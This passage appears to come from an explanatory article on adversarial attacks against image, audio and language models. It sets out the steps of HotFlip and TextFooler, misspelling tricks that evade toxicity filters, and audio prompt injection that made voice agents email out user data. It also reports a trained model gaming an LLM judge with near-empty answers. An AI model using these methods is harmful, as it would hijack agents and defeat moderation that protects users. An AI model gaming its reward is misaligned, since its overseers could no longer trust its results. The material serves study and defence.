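Tests that keep the attack the same give better evidence about newer models. M-Attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on models such as GPT-4o, but 40% on the two GPT-6 models. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports a similar drop for an older attack that alters a picture and its caption together, then asks the model whether they match. It succeeded about 69% of the time on the two small GPT-4.1 models, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 33% on GPT-5 nano. Newer models thus seem to resist old attacks better, and improved attacks then regain some of the lost success rate. The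 2025 study nevertheless concludes that larger and more capable models are easier to attack. Its method uses the model's answers to the attacker's queries to guide the attack, and a more capable model may give more useful answers.

In April 2026, Chen, Wang and colleagues published *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, a study of models that take in speech, music or other recordings and respond to them. They consider an attacker who can alter a recording but not the user's request. For instance, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a meeting from a recording that the attacker has altered. The attacker does not know what the user will ask, so the same altered recording has to work with many requests. Chen and colleagues optimised it over a range of requests and also trained it to draw more of the model's attention to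 the altered sound.

The method also disguises the change by spreading it over time and pitch, as echoes do, rather than adding faint noise. The recording then sounds as if it was made in a slightly different room. The method limits the change by requiring the result to stay similar to the original, which suits listeners better than a cap on each number in the waveform. On 13 models, average success ranged from 79% to 96% with requests not used in the optimisation. The induced behaviour ranged from refusing the user's request to misusing tools.

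These attacks are white-box, meaning the attacker needs the model's architecture and parameters. Many companies publish their audio models or closely related ones, which makes this requirement easier to meet. Recordings prepared on the researchers' own computers also worked on commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure. The agents ran sensitive searches, downloaded files from a source the attacker controlled and emailed out the user's information.

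## How can text be altered without changing what it means?

A pixel's brightness can change from 120 to 121 without anybody noticing, but the smallest change to a sentence is adding, removing or replacing one character, which readers can usually see. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, conclude that an indistinguishable change, the ideal for images, has no clear counterpart in text. Altered text therefore only has to keep the same correct answer, even if readers notice the change.

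The gradient is also less useful for text than for images, because a step along it does not lead to a word. A neural network first converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that words with similar uses get similar lists. An attacker can calculate how to shift the numbers for "good" to raise the loss, but the shifted list almost never belongs to any word. The nearest real word is still "good" after a small step, and after a large one it may be "bad", since the two words occur in the same kinds of sentences.

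*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) points out that a model should change its answer when "this was a good movie" becomes "this was a bad movie". A perturbation budget cannot rule out such reversals. The nearest equivalent for text is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) uses it to describe attacks on both characters and words. Counted in letters, "good" is three edits from "bad" but eight from "terrific", so any budget that allows the near-synonym also allows the reversal.

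Researchers usually sort text attacks by the size of the unit each attack changes. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026) lists characters, words, tokens (the fragments a model splits its input into) and sentences.

### Changing letters

Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a classifier to sort news items into four topics. It classified a report about the mood in Soweto, a South African township, as World news with 57% confidence. When they changed "mood" to "mooP", it labeled the report Science and Technology with 95% confidence.

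Their white-box method, HotFlip, uses the gradient to rank possible replacements instead of taking a step along it. The classifier receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet. The entry for the actual character is 1 and the rest are 0. Replacing character a at position i with character b lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. If the loss L changed at a constant rate along the way, the total change would be

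ΔL ≈ ∂L/∂xᵢ(b) − ∂L/∂xᵢ(a)

where xᵢ(b) is the entry for b at position i. This is a first-order estimate, since it uses only the slope at the starting point. One backward pass through the network gives all the slopes, and HotFlip picks the position and character with the largest difference. Suppose the slope at the last letter of "mood" is −0.2 for "d" and 1.1 for "P". The estimated rise in the loss is then 1.3. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 possible single replacements, and without the estimate an attacker would have to run the classifier on every one.

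The estimate is less accurate for text than for images because replacing a character is never a small step. HotFlip reduces the error by recomputing the gradient after each replacement and using beam search, which carries forward the ten most promising versions of the text. When limited to changing 10% of the characters, it made the classifier give wrong answers with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the texts.

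The classifier builds its representation of a word from the spelling, so one wrong letter can make the word look like a different one to the classifier. The closest words to "loral", a misspelling of "local", were "moral" and "coral". People rely on context and are much less affected. When Ebrahimi and colleagues asked online workers to sort the news items, median accuracy was 87.5% on the originals and 85.7% on the altered ones. The researchers had excluded most replacements that produced another real word, which probably helped the workers.

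Attackers can find misspellings that work by trial and error, without a gradient. For *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues typed altered insults into Perspective's demonstration page in February 2017. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, had built Perspective to score comments for toxicity and help publishers moderate discussions. Changing "idiot" to "idiiot" lowered one comment's score from 84% to 20%, and adding a dot inside "stupid" lowered another's from 86% to 2%. All nine sample comments they altered scored 20% or below. Perspective was fairly robust to random misspellings, so an attacker had to try several, but a misspelling that worked in one comment was likely to work in others.

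Hosseini and colleagues also found that the system, though oversensitive to spelling, was overstable to negation. Adding "not" to the comment "It's stupid and wrong" reversed its meaning but lowered the score only from 89% to 83%. Their nine hand-picked comments show that such failures exist, but not how common they are.

Perspective API, which produced those scores, will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. They also report that Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a log of the changes, so results from different years are not comparable.

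Kang, Miao and colleagues published a more systematic test, *ContiGuard*, in 2026. They applied nine kinds of change to English comments and ran several toxicity detectors on the altered comments. Two kinds added text around the comment, and the other seven changed its wording. The table gives the percentage of comments that two commercial services classified correctly after each of those seven changes.

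| Change | Perspective | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting symbols (i#dio!t) | 77.2 | 66.2 |
| Repeating letters (iiiddiott) | 64.6 | 52.2 |
| Swapping letters (idito) | 70.5 | 61.1 |
| Removing letters (idot) | 60.5 | 56.5 |
| Look-alike characters (id10t) | 64.8 | 50.8 |
| Masking letters with asterisks | 63.3 | 59.4 |
| Abbreviations and slang (BTM for "bite me") | 50.9 | 51.0 |

Judging by the average drops Kang and colleagues report, the two services scored roughly 87% and 84% on unaltered comments, compared with 50% for guessing between two labels. The changes followed fixed recipes and were not tailored to either service, so a search like HotFlip's could probably lower the scores further. However, Kang and colleagues describe their changes as more extreme than those people make in practice, and some readers would not understand "BTM".

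General-purpose language models seem to cope better with misspellings. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reviews earlier tests and reports that GPT-4 was the most resilient model, approaching human ability. But look-alike characters still cause errors. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge whether Chinese posts were harmful. The researchers altered the posts by splitting characters into their parts or imitating those parts with symbols from other scripts. For example, 加 ("add") became 力口 or, in Japanese letters, カロ. Two readers identified 99% of the altered characters without any context.

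After these changes, the models were still right in 75.7% of the cases they had originally got right. The share of harmful posts they missed rose by 6.1 percentage points on average, and by 12.5 points when the alterations covered the whole post. Telling the models that characters might be disguised helped only slightly.

The loss of a quarter of the correct answers overstates the effect, because overall accuracy fell by only 5 points. On a balanced subset, the models began with about 65% accuracy. If that holds for the full set, the lost answers amounted to about 16 points, so the new spelling must also have turned many wrong answers into right ones. Many of the posts were probably borderline, since the annotators often disagreed about the labels at first.

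### Changing words

Swapping whole words avoids misspellings but is more likely to change the meaning. HotFlip's estimate also works for words, with one entry per dictionary word instead of one per character. Ebrahimi and colleagues added three rules to protect the meaning: the embeddings of the old and new words had to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means they point in the same direction), both words had to be the same part of speech, and common function words could not be replaced. *OutFlip* (2021) writes the first two rules as explicit constraints on the search for the largest estimated rise in loss.

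One resulting change replaced "good" with "terrific" in a scathing review that said "Enigma" was a good name for such an obtuse film. The classifier then called the review positive. With all the rules applied, however, the method found only 41 examples with one or two swaps, or 2% of the reviews the classifier had got right.

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, finds many more. It is a black-box attack that relies on the model's confidence scores. It begins by measuring the importance of each word w in a text X with correct label Y:

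importance(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

where F_Y is the model's score for Y. If deleting w changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's score. The search then runs as follows.

1. Sort the words by importance and drop function words such as "the".
2. Take the most important word not yet tried. List the 50 words with the closest embeddings, and keep those that are similar enough and are the same part of speech.
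3. Put each candidate into the text. Discard it if a separate program, which converts sentences into lists of numbers, finds the new text too different from the old one.
4. Run the model on the remaining versions. If any of them changes the label, return the one most similar to the original and stop.
5. Otherwise, keep the swap that most reduces the score for Y, and go back to step 2. If no words remain, the attack has failed.

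For example, TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally estranged from reality" to "fully estranged from reality" in a negative review. The model's answer changed from negative to positive.

The main target was BERT, a Google language model that researchers adapt to particular tasks. TextFooler cut its accuracy on film reviews averaging 215 words from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words. Each attack took about 1,100 queries. Ranking the words by importance made the attack much more effective. On a set of shorter reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, but only to 68.3% when it picked the words at random. Texts altered to fool one model often failed to fool others. Two other classifiers still got about 85% of the longer reviews right after TextFooler had altered them to fool BERT. The attack is still a standard test, and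 *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses it on BERT and the newer Flan-T5.

### Rewriting whole sentences

A paraphrase can reword a whole sentence at once, turning "The plot never drags" into "At no point does the story slow down". In 2018 Mohit Iyyer and colleagues used translation systems to generate paraphrases for attacks. The same year, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues used translation to derive general rewriting rules. Jin and colleagues report that human judges preferred the resulting examples to ones written by people.

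Edit distance is not a useful limit on paraphrases, because a perfect paraphrase may differ from the original in almost every letter. Morris and colleagues did not determine how well BERT would withstand paraphrases that strictly preserved meaning and grammar.

### Does the meaning really stay the same?

Jin and colleagues asked human judges to assess 100 altered film reviews. The judges gave 92% of them the same label as the originals, and rated their similarity to the originals at 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Jin and colleagues also acknowledged errors, such as "shows the ransom money" becoming "testify the ransom money".

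Morris and colleagues suspected that judges call two passages "similar" if only a few words differ, so they then asked judges whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and those of an earlier word-swapping attack averaged 2.70. In one case, TextFooler had changed praise for a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which a model could reasonably call negative.

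They also tightened TextFooler's limits until judges agreed, on average, that the changes preserved the meaning. They raised the required similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on one set of film reviews, from 86.6% to 10.6% on another, and from 93.2% to 5.3% on reviews of businesses. HotFlip's 2% is similarly low. These rates are lower limits, though, because another search might find examples that TextFooler missed, and the strict thresholds exclude some acceptable swaps.

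Many of the bad swaps come from treating a dictionary's synonyms as interchangeable. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives the example of "I highly recommend it", where "recommend" means to praise. "Urge" is a synonym of "recommend" only in the sense of pressing for something. The paper examined 26,600 swaps by PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. Only 20% of the new words matched the original word's sense, and 75% were synonyms of some other sense. TextFooler's candidate words were worse. On average, only about one in 30 was a WordNet synonym of the original word in any sense, though this count leaves out acceptable replacements that the dictionary doesn't list.

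Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) reach the most severe verdict in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, estimating that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve the meaning. They showed online workers individual word swaps from four attacks, with a few words of context, and asked whether the meaning survived. The workers at least somewhat agreed that it did for 24% of TextFooler's swaps, 13% of PWWS's, and 7% and 3% of those from two attacks that use BERT to suggest words. Hauser and colleagues counted an altered text as valid only if every swap in it was valid, so they estimated that a text with k swaps is valid with probability pᵏ, where p is the share of swaps that are valid. For three TextFooler swaps, that is 0.24³, or about 1.4%. The 96% to 99% estimate comes from averaging over the number of swaps that each attack makes.

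This estimate is probably too pessimistic. The formula treats swaps as independent, but good swaps may cluster in texts whose words are easy to replace. In the extreme case, where each text's swaps were either all good or all bad and every text had the same number of swaps, 24% of the texts would be valid, whatever that number was. Hauser and colleagues argue that their assumption instead makes the estimate too optimistic, partly because readers are less likely to accept several changes together than one at a time.

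Keeping the meaning is also different from keeping the correct label. Replacing "film" with "motorbike" in a glowing review changes the meaning, but the review is still positive. This helps explain how TextFooler could keep the label in 92% of cases while most of its swaps changed the meaning. When *Double Perturbation* (2021) tested whether synonym swaps keep the label, annotators saw the same sentiment before and after the swap in 85% of ordinary sentences, but in only 71% of the sentences an attack had built to be vulnerable to it. Morris and colleagues give an example of the reverse, in which changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's.

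In these checks, character changes preserve meaning better than word swaps do. *Robustness in Both Domains* cites a finding that 56.5% of one set of attacks changed the meaning, so it covers only character changes.

### Dividing the change in output by the change in input

Henderson and colleagues proposed in 2018 to stop requiring that the meaning stay fixed. If an attack changes the meaning a little, the model's output may change a little too, and only a disproportionate change suggests a mistake. They call the ratio adversarial gain:

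β = D_out(φ_out(f(x)), φ_out(f(x′))) / D_in(φ_in(x), φ_in(x′))

Here x is the original text, x′ the altered one and f the model. Each φ converts a text or an output into a form that can be compared, and each D is a distance. The baseline is the same ratio for pairs of ordinary, unrelated texts.

They tried it on a program that summarises news and on a sentiment classifier, where they used HotFlip's word attack without its similarity rule. They measured the distance between texts by counting changed words or by comparing the texts' InferSent sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers. They measured change in the classifier's output by counting a change of label as 1 or by calculating how far the probabilities moved. The table gives average gains, with 95% or similar bootstrap confidence bounds in brackets.

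| Task | Distance between texts | Distance between outputs | Ordinary pairs | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Words changed | Label changed | 0.018 (0.016 to 0.019) | 0.241 (0.227 to 0.255) |
| Sentiment | Words changed | Probabilities | 0.008 (0.007 to 0.008) | 0.121 (0.115 to 0.127) |
| Sentiment | InferSent | Label changed | 1.18 (1.10 to 1.27) | 22.6 (−3.96 to 42.5) |
| Sentiment | InferSent | Probabilities | 0.85 (0.79 to 0.91) | 13.75 (−1.93 to 25.32) |
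| Summarisation | InferSent | InferSent | 2.17 (2.14 to 2.20) | 134.6 (102.3 to 163.1) |

Gain rose at least thirteenfold in every row. But a ratio of two distances cannot be negative, so the bounds below zero suggest that a few very large values dominate those averages. Such values arise when the InferSent distance between two texts is close to zero, because the formula divides by that distance. One news item reached a gain of 4,694 after the attack replaced "hamas-led" with "gaza-israel".

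The measure works as intended on a line saying that a film "ranks among" an actor's best screen work. The classifier was almost certain that this was positive, until the attack added the words "cram" and "cheesy" and the probability of "positive" fell to 34%. Because the label changed, this would ordinarily count as a successful attack. But the gain was only 1.34, not far above the 0.85 for ordinary pairs. Henderson and colleagues conclude that the model is less likely to have made a mistake here, because a reader who sees "cheesy" might also change their mind.

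Another example shows how much the gain depends on the measured distance between texts. The attack added "fiorentino" and "brio" to a line calling a film benign but forgettable, and the classifier switched from negative to positive. "Brio" means liveliness, so it could justify the new answer about as well as "cheesy" did. But the distance between the two versions, measured with InferSent, was zero, which made the gain infinite.

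Hauser and colleagues found a similar weakness in another sentence-embedding program. Human ratings tended to rise with the program's similarity scores, but of the four attacks, the one with the strictest limit on those scores received the worst ratings. So adversarial gain does not require deciding whether the meaning stayed the same, but it still requires a reliable measure of how much the meaning changed.

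## Why do models give confident answers to meaningless images and text?

Every altered example starts from an ordinary sample. In their 2014 study of fooling images, Nguyen and colleagues instead searched for images from scratch, guided only by a classifier's confidence. The search produced static and abstract patterns rather than the recognisable pictures they had hoped for, and the classifiers labelled many of these patterns with more than 99% confidence.

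### Breeding images for a classifier

The search was an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to good candidates and keeps the improvements. It stored the best image found so far for every class, and repeated three steps:

1. Pick a stored image at random and change it slightly.
2. Run the classifier on the new image to get a confidence for each class.
3. Store the new image for every class in which it beats the current best.

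A changed "baseball" image could therefore become the highest-scoring "lizard" image so far. The search doesn't require gradients, so it also works as a black-box attack on any model that outputs confidence scores.

How the images look depends on how the search encodes them. In the direct encoding, every pixel has its own numbers, which start out random and change independently, so the images look like static. In the pattern-based encoding, a small network called a CPPN (compositional pattern-producing network) takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. The search changes this network, so a single change affects many pixels, and shapes tend to repeat or mirror each other. CPPNs can also produce recognisable objects, which visitors to the website Picbreeder had already bred by picking the images they liked.

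The first target was LeNet, a small network that misclassified 0.94% of ordinary MNIST digits. With the direct encoding, every run produced unrecognisable images for all ten digits at 99.99% confidence within 50 generations. The pattern-based encoding took a few generations. Its images for "1" tended to have vertical bars, and its images for "2" tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

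AlexNet, with its 1,000 ImageNet classes, was harder to fool with static.

| Images | Median confidence |
|---|---|
| Directly encoded, after 20,000 generations | 21.59% |
| Pattern-based, after 5,000 generations | 88.11% |
| Real photographs, classified correctly | 86.7% |
| Real photographs, classified wrongly | 33.7% |

Even the direct encoding reached 99% confidence for 45 classes. AlexNet assigned the typical patterned image about as much confidence as a photograph it classified correctly, so no confidence threshold could separate the two.

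The evolutionary algorithm had the least success producing images that the network confidently labeled as dogs or cats. ImageNet has many classes of each, and Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations for why this might matter. The network may have learned these animals better because it saw more pictures of them, or an image that scores highly for one breed may also score highly for similar breeds, so the network divides the probability among them.

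Gradient ascent, the third method, started from the average training image plus faint noise and followed the gradient until the confidence reached 99.99%. These images were mostly unrecognisable too. When Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty on large pixel values, parts of objects such as dog faces became visible, and the average confidence fell to 98.6%.

### Do other networks make the same mistakes?

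Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and gave each network the patterned images evolved for the other. The two ImageNet networks agreed on the label for 64.4% of the images, and the two digit networks for 46.0%. But both networks gave the same label with at least 99% confidence for only 6.1% of the ImageNet images and 27.3% of the digit images.

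About one image in five kept its label between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, compared with the one in 1,000 expected from guessing. When the search used the average confidence of three networks, it still reached 90% for 231 classes.

Retraining a network on fooling images did not protect it from new ones in an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. They added an eleventh class, "fooling images", to the digit data, retrained the network, evolved new images against it, and added those to the eleventh class. They repeated these steps until they had trained 15 networks. By the end, almost a quarter of the training images were fooling images, yet the network still classified newly evolved images with a median confidence of 99.15%.

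The same remedy worked much better on ImageNet. After one round of retraining with 9,000 fooling images, the network's median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, and its error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. But the retrained network put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images into the fooling class. It had learned to detect the style of the encoding, which would probably not help against static or images made by gradient ascent.

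### Why does nothing lower the confidence?

A classifier usually turns its scores f₁, …, f_K into probabilities with the softmax function:

confidence in class k = exp(f_k) / Σᵣ exp(fᵣ)

The probabilities must add up to one, so "none of these" is not an option. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. If one of 1,000 scores is 10 and the rest are 0, the confidence is about 96%. It is also about 96% if that one score is −90 and the rest are −100, although such low scores might suggest that nothing fits.

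A network could give static the same score for every class, but training does not encourage this. The loss depends only on the training images, and it falls whenever the network separates their classes better. Red stitching on a white background may be enough to distinguish baseballs from the 999 other classes, and the evolved "baseball" image contained little else. The "remote control" image was a grid of buttons. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements from such images, the network's confidence often dropped a little, so the extra copies had been raising it.

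Nguyen and colleagues therefore blame discriminative training, which teaches a model only the probability of a label given an image. A generative model also learns how probable the image is, so it could in principle lower its confidence when the image is improbable, but in 2014 no generative model could handle ImageNet. However, *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) cites later findings that generative models can assign high probability to images unlike those they were trained on.

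Hein and colleagues also proved that for networks built from ReLU units, a very common kind, confidence approaches 100% as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, t) for an input t. A network of these units divides the input space into finitely many pieces and is exactly linear within each. The proof looks at what happens along the ray αx, for any input x, as α grows.

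1. Each piece is convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points stays inside it. A ray that leaves a piece can therefore never return. Since there are finitely many pieces, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
2. Within that last piece, every score is a straight line in α, f_k(αx) = s_k·α + a_k.
3. Let k* be the class with the steepest slope. Its lead over any other class l is (s_k* − s_l)·α + (a_k* − a_l), which grows without limit.
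4. The confidence in k* is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−lead over l)), with the sum running over the other classes. Every term in the sum shrinks to zero, so the confidence approaches 1.

With two classes and a lead of 0.1·α, the confidence is 52% at α = 1, 73% at α = 10 and 99.3% at α = 50. The proof assumes that no two classes have identical weights within a piece, and a normally trained network is very unlikely to violate this. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a standard correction for overconfidence, only means that the input must be scaled further to reach the same confidence. In a radial basis function network, however, the scores fade to zero far from the stored patterns, and the confidence falls to 1/K for K classes, or 10% for ten. High confidence far from the data therefore comes from the network's design, and other classifiers can avoid it.

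Pixel values have limits, however, so the far end of the ray is not a valid image and the theorem doesn't apply directly to pictures. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by multiplying random noise images by α until a network was 99.9% confident. The median α was 1.5 for a digit network and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network. After they clipped the pixels back to the valid range, the network still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images on each of the four datasets.

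They also trained networks to give noise the same probability for every class. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 82.5% on noise, and this training cut it to 10.0%. But searching near each noise image for the one that made the network most confident brought the average back up to 98.5%. Training on the images found this way lowered that figure to 11.2%, without raising the error rate on ordinary images. Average confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100, whose classes differ from CIFAR-10's, stayed at 76.4%.

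### Removing the content and keeping the answer

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, reach meaningless images from the opposite direction. They start with a correctly classified photograph and move far away from it while the network's answer stays the same:

minimise L(θ, x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≥ δ

Here y is the photograph's correct label and δ is the smallest change allowed. The attack takes repeated gradient steps, as projected gradient descent does, but each step lowers the loss for the correct label instead of raising it. The model is overstable, since its prediction does not change when the meaning disappears.

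Nie and colleagues set the size of the change to 80 on the 0–255 scale and took 250 steps. The resulting images looked like noise, with a structural similarity to the originals below 0.01, where 1 means identical. The target network still assigned the original label to 43.5% to 94.4% of them, depending on the network and the attack variant. Other networks assigned the original label less than 4% of the time.

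They conclude that the target network still finds the picture's semantic content in the noise. The poor transfer suggests otherwise, because another good classifier should also be able to use any content that remains. A simpler explanation is that these are fooling images whose chosen label happens to be the starting photograph's. The same search would presumably work for other labels.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) measures how much recognisable content is left in similar images, using CLIP, a model trained on a wide range of captioned pictures, as a stand-in for human viewers. At the largest changes, the target network still classified every image correctly, while CLIP's accuracy fell to 24% on CIFAR-10 and 33% on ImageNet, compared with 10% for guessing. Random noise of the same strength left CLIP at 61% on ImageNet, so the search destroyed more recognisable content than noise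 did on that dataset. On CIFAR-10, noise destroyed more. At one moderate setting, CLIP scored 66% on the images produced by the search and 17% on the noisy ones.

Deleting words can remove a text's content. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) introduced input reduction, which deletes the least important words one at a time for as long as the model's answer stays the same. It ranks words much as TextFooler does, by how far the model's confidence in its original answer falls without them, but TextFooler replaces the most important words to change the answer.

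One test paragraph in the reading task says that Nikola Tesla used John Jacob Astor's money to fund his Colorado Springs experiments. A question-answering model was asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" and answered correctly with 78% confidence. Input reduction cut the question down to "did", and the model gave the same answer with 91% confidence. Reduced questions averaged 2.3 words across the task. People scored 80.6 out of 100 on the full questions and 31.7 on the reduced ones. When they compared reduced questions with randomly shortened ones, they preferred each about half the time.

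The paragraph stayed whole, though, so the model may have picked the most likely-looking answer from it. That guess can be reasonable, in which case the only fault is the model's confidence. The mistake is clearer in another example, where a paragraph says where two American football teams practised and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Input reduction deleted "Broncos" first. Without that word, nobody can tell which team the question means, but the model's confidence hardly changed.

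Feng and colleagues then trained the models further, rewarding them for spreading their probabilities evenly on reduced inputs. Accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall, and the average reduced question in the reading task grew to 5.0 words. One question that had been reduced to "did" before this training was now reduced to "spend Astor money on ?", at 52% confidence. Training on randomly shortened inputs had no such effect, so the training had to include the particular inputs that exposed the model's overconfidence.

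### Empty answers and irrelevant instructions

A language model can reply in free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. But many developers use language models as judges that must answer yes or no. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and a response, and decides whether the response is correct. An empty response should be the easiest case, because the judge can always answer "no".

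Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered by accident that a language model used as a judge can approve responses with almost no content. They were training another model by reinforcement learning, with the judge's approval as the reward, when that model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had learned to write only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept approving them. The researchers then submitted ten near-empty responses, including a blank space and a colon, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The table gives the percentage that five of these judges approved.

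| Judge | Average | Highest for one response on one set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |

Claude accepted a blank space as the solution to more than half of a set of high-school mathematics problems, which was its worst result.

One possible cause is that the judge solves the problem itself and compares its own solution with the reference, ignoring the response. Two findings by Zhao and colleagues fit this explanation. When they removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's approval rate fell from 87.6% to zero on primary-school arithmetic and from 51.4% to 4.9% on one of two sets of general questions. When they asked the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to reason step by step and took a majority vote, its rate on the same arithmetic problems rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. The explanation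 fits less well for the other set of general questions, NaturalReasoning, where removing the question cut the larger model's rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

Zhao and colleagues remedied this with a simple change to the training data. They took the first sentences of 20,000 solutions, which usually just state what is to be solved, labelled them as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting judge models marked fewer than 1% of the near-empty responses as correct on average. The smaller model's verdicts matched those of human judges as closely as GPT-4o's did.

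Meaningless text can also affect a model when it accompanies a sensible question. *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, May 2026) searched for instructions that have nothing to do with the task but change how well a model does it. A language model wrote 24 candidates about topics such as personas, rituals or tone, and a filter rejected any that used words from the task's subject. The researchers tried the rest on questions with known answers, had the five best rewritten into 24 new ones, and repeated this for three rounds.

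On Qwen3.5-27B, the best irrelevant instructions averaged 73.2% accuracy over seven benchmarks. PromptWizard, a tool that optimises relevant instructions, reached 68.0%, and the best general-purpose prompt 60.1%. On the three smaller models, the irrelevant instructions did slightly worse than the best alternative. Part of the gain may come from the format of the answers. The general-purpose prompts scored between 47% and 83% on primary-school arithmetic, which is low for a model of this size, and some of those errors may be answers the scoring program failed to read.

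Format is a less likely explanation for the steering results. Batorski and colleagues also searched for irrelevant instructions that made a model choose option A, whatever the question. With these instructions, Qwen3.5-27B chose A 99.7% of the time on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 92.2% when told directly to pick the first answer. Irrelevant instructions were less effective than a direct order at getting the same model to answer arithmetic problems with a prime number, succeeding 15.4% of the time compared with 65.7%.

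The most relevant test of obfuscated examples used gibberish made up mostly of digits, punctuation and consonant clusters, with just enough English to fix the form of the answer. On the science questions, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy to 55.2%, about the same as readable irrelevant text did, but it got the model to choose option A only 56.7% of the time. Gibberish can change a model's general behaviour, but in this test only readable text reliably produced one particular answer. The instructions that cause wrong answers are also concatenative examples, because they leave the question itself intact.

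### Where do current models decline?

Modern chat models sometimes recognise that an image is noise. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) asked GPT-4V about a photograph of a sheep with increasing amounts of noise. The model first named the ear tag correctly, then reported a blue blanket with 90% confidence, and finally described only "pixelated and multicolored noise patterns". A Claude model did worse with a blurred photograph of a bridge in Kyoto. Its answers became vaguer as the blur increased, and it finally placed the scene at Lake Como with 75% confidence.

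Models can answer confidently even when the image is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images in 20 subject areas without attaching any. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. Typical benchmark instructions raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a missing scan or photograph, its answers often included heart attacks and melanoma.

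Confident answers about missing images can score well. Without the images, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six benchmarks, because the questions revealed so much about the answers. But accuracy fell when the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess. The model evidently doesn't treat a missing image as a reason to guess until someone tells it the image is missing.

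Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace this to the training loss, much as Nguyen and colleagues did for classifiers. They compare the best possible model with the best one that ignores the image:

loss(ignores image) − loss(best) = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. If the question nearly determines the answer, ignoring the image barely increases the loss. Training data also rarely pair a question with a blank or unrelated image, so declining to answer rarely reduces the loss.

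Ahmed and colleagues added such pairs to the training data, with a refusal as the correct response. On ten open models, the share of blank or wrong images that drew an unsupported answer fell from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%. The models stopped giving unsupported answers to blank images, and most remaining errors involved a wrong image of the right type, such as another patient's X-ray. The training also made models sometimes decline to answer questions about valid images. For one model, this happened between 3.5% and 25% of the time, depending on the random seed used in training. The test images were of the same three types as the training images, and nobody had optimised them against the retrained models. Nguyen and colleagues' digit networks failed on images optimised in that way.

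For text, results vary widely between developers. BullshitBench consists of questions that sound technical but make no sense. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every developer accepted such questions at least half the time until late 2025, when Claude models began to challenge more than 70% of them. Arena reports that extended reasoning made the problem worse for most other model families. petergpt's *BullshitBench v2* added GPT-5.5's chat model in May 2026. The model clearly rejected 34 of the 100 questions and partly challenged another 39.

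## How can noise be heard as a voice command?

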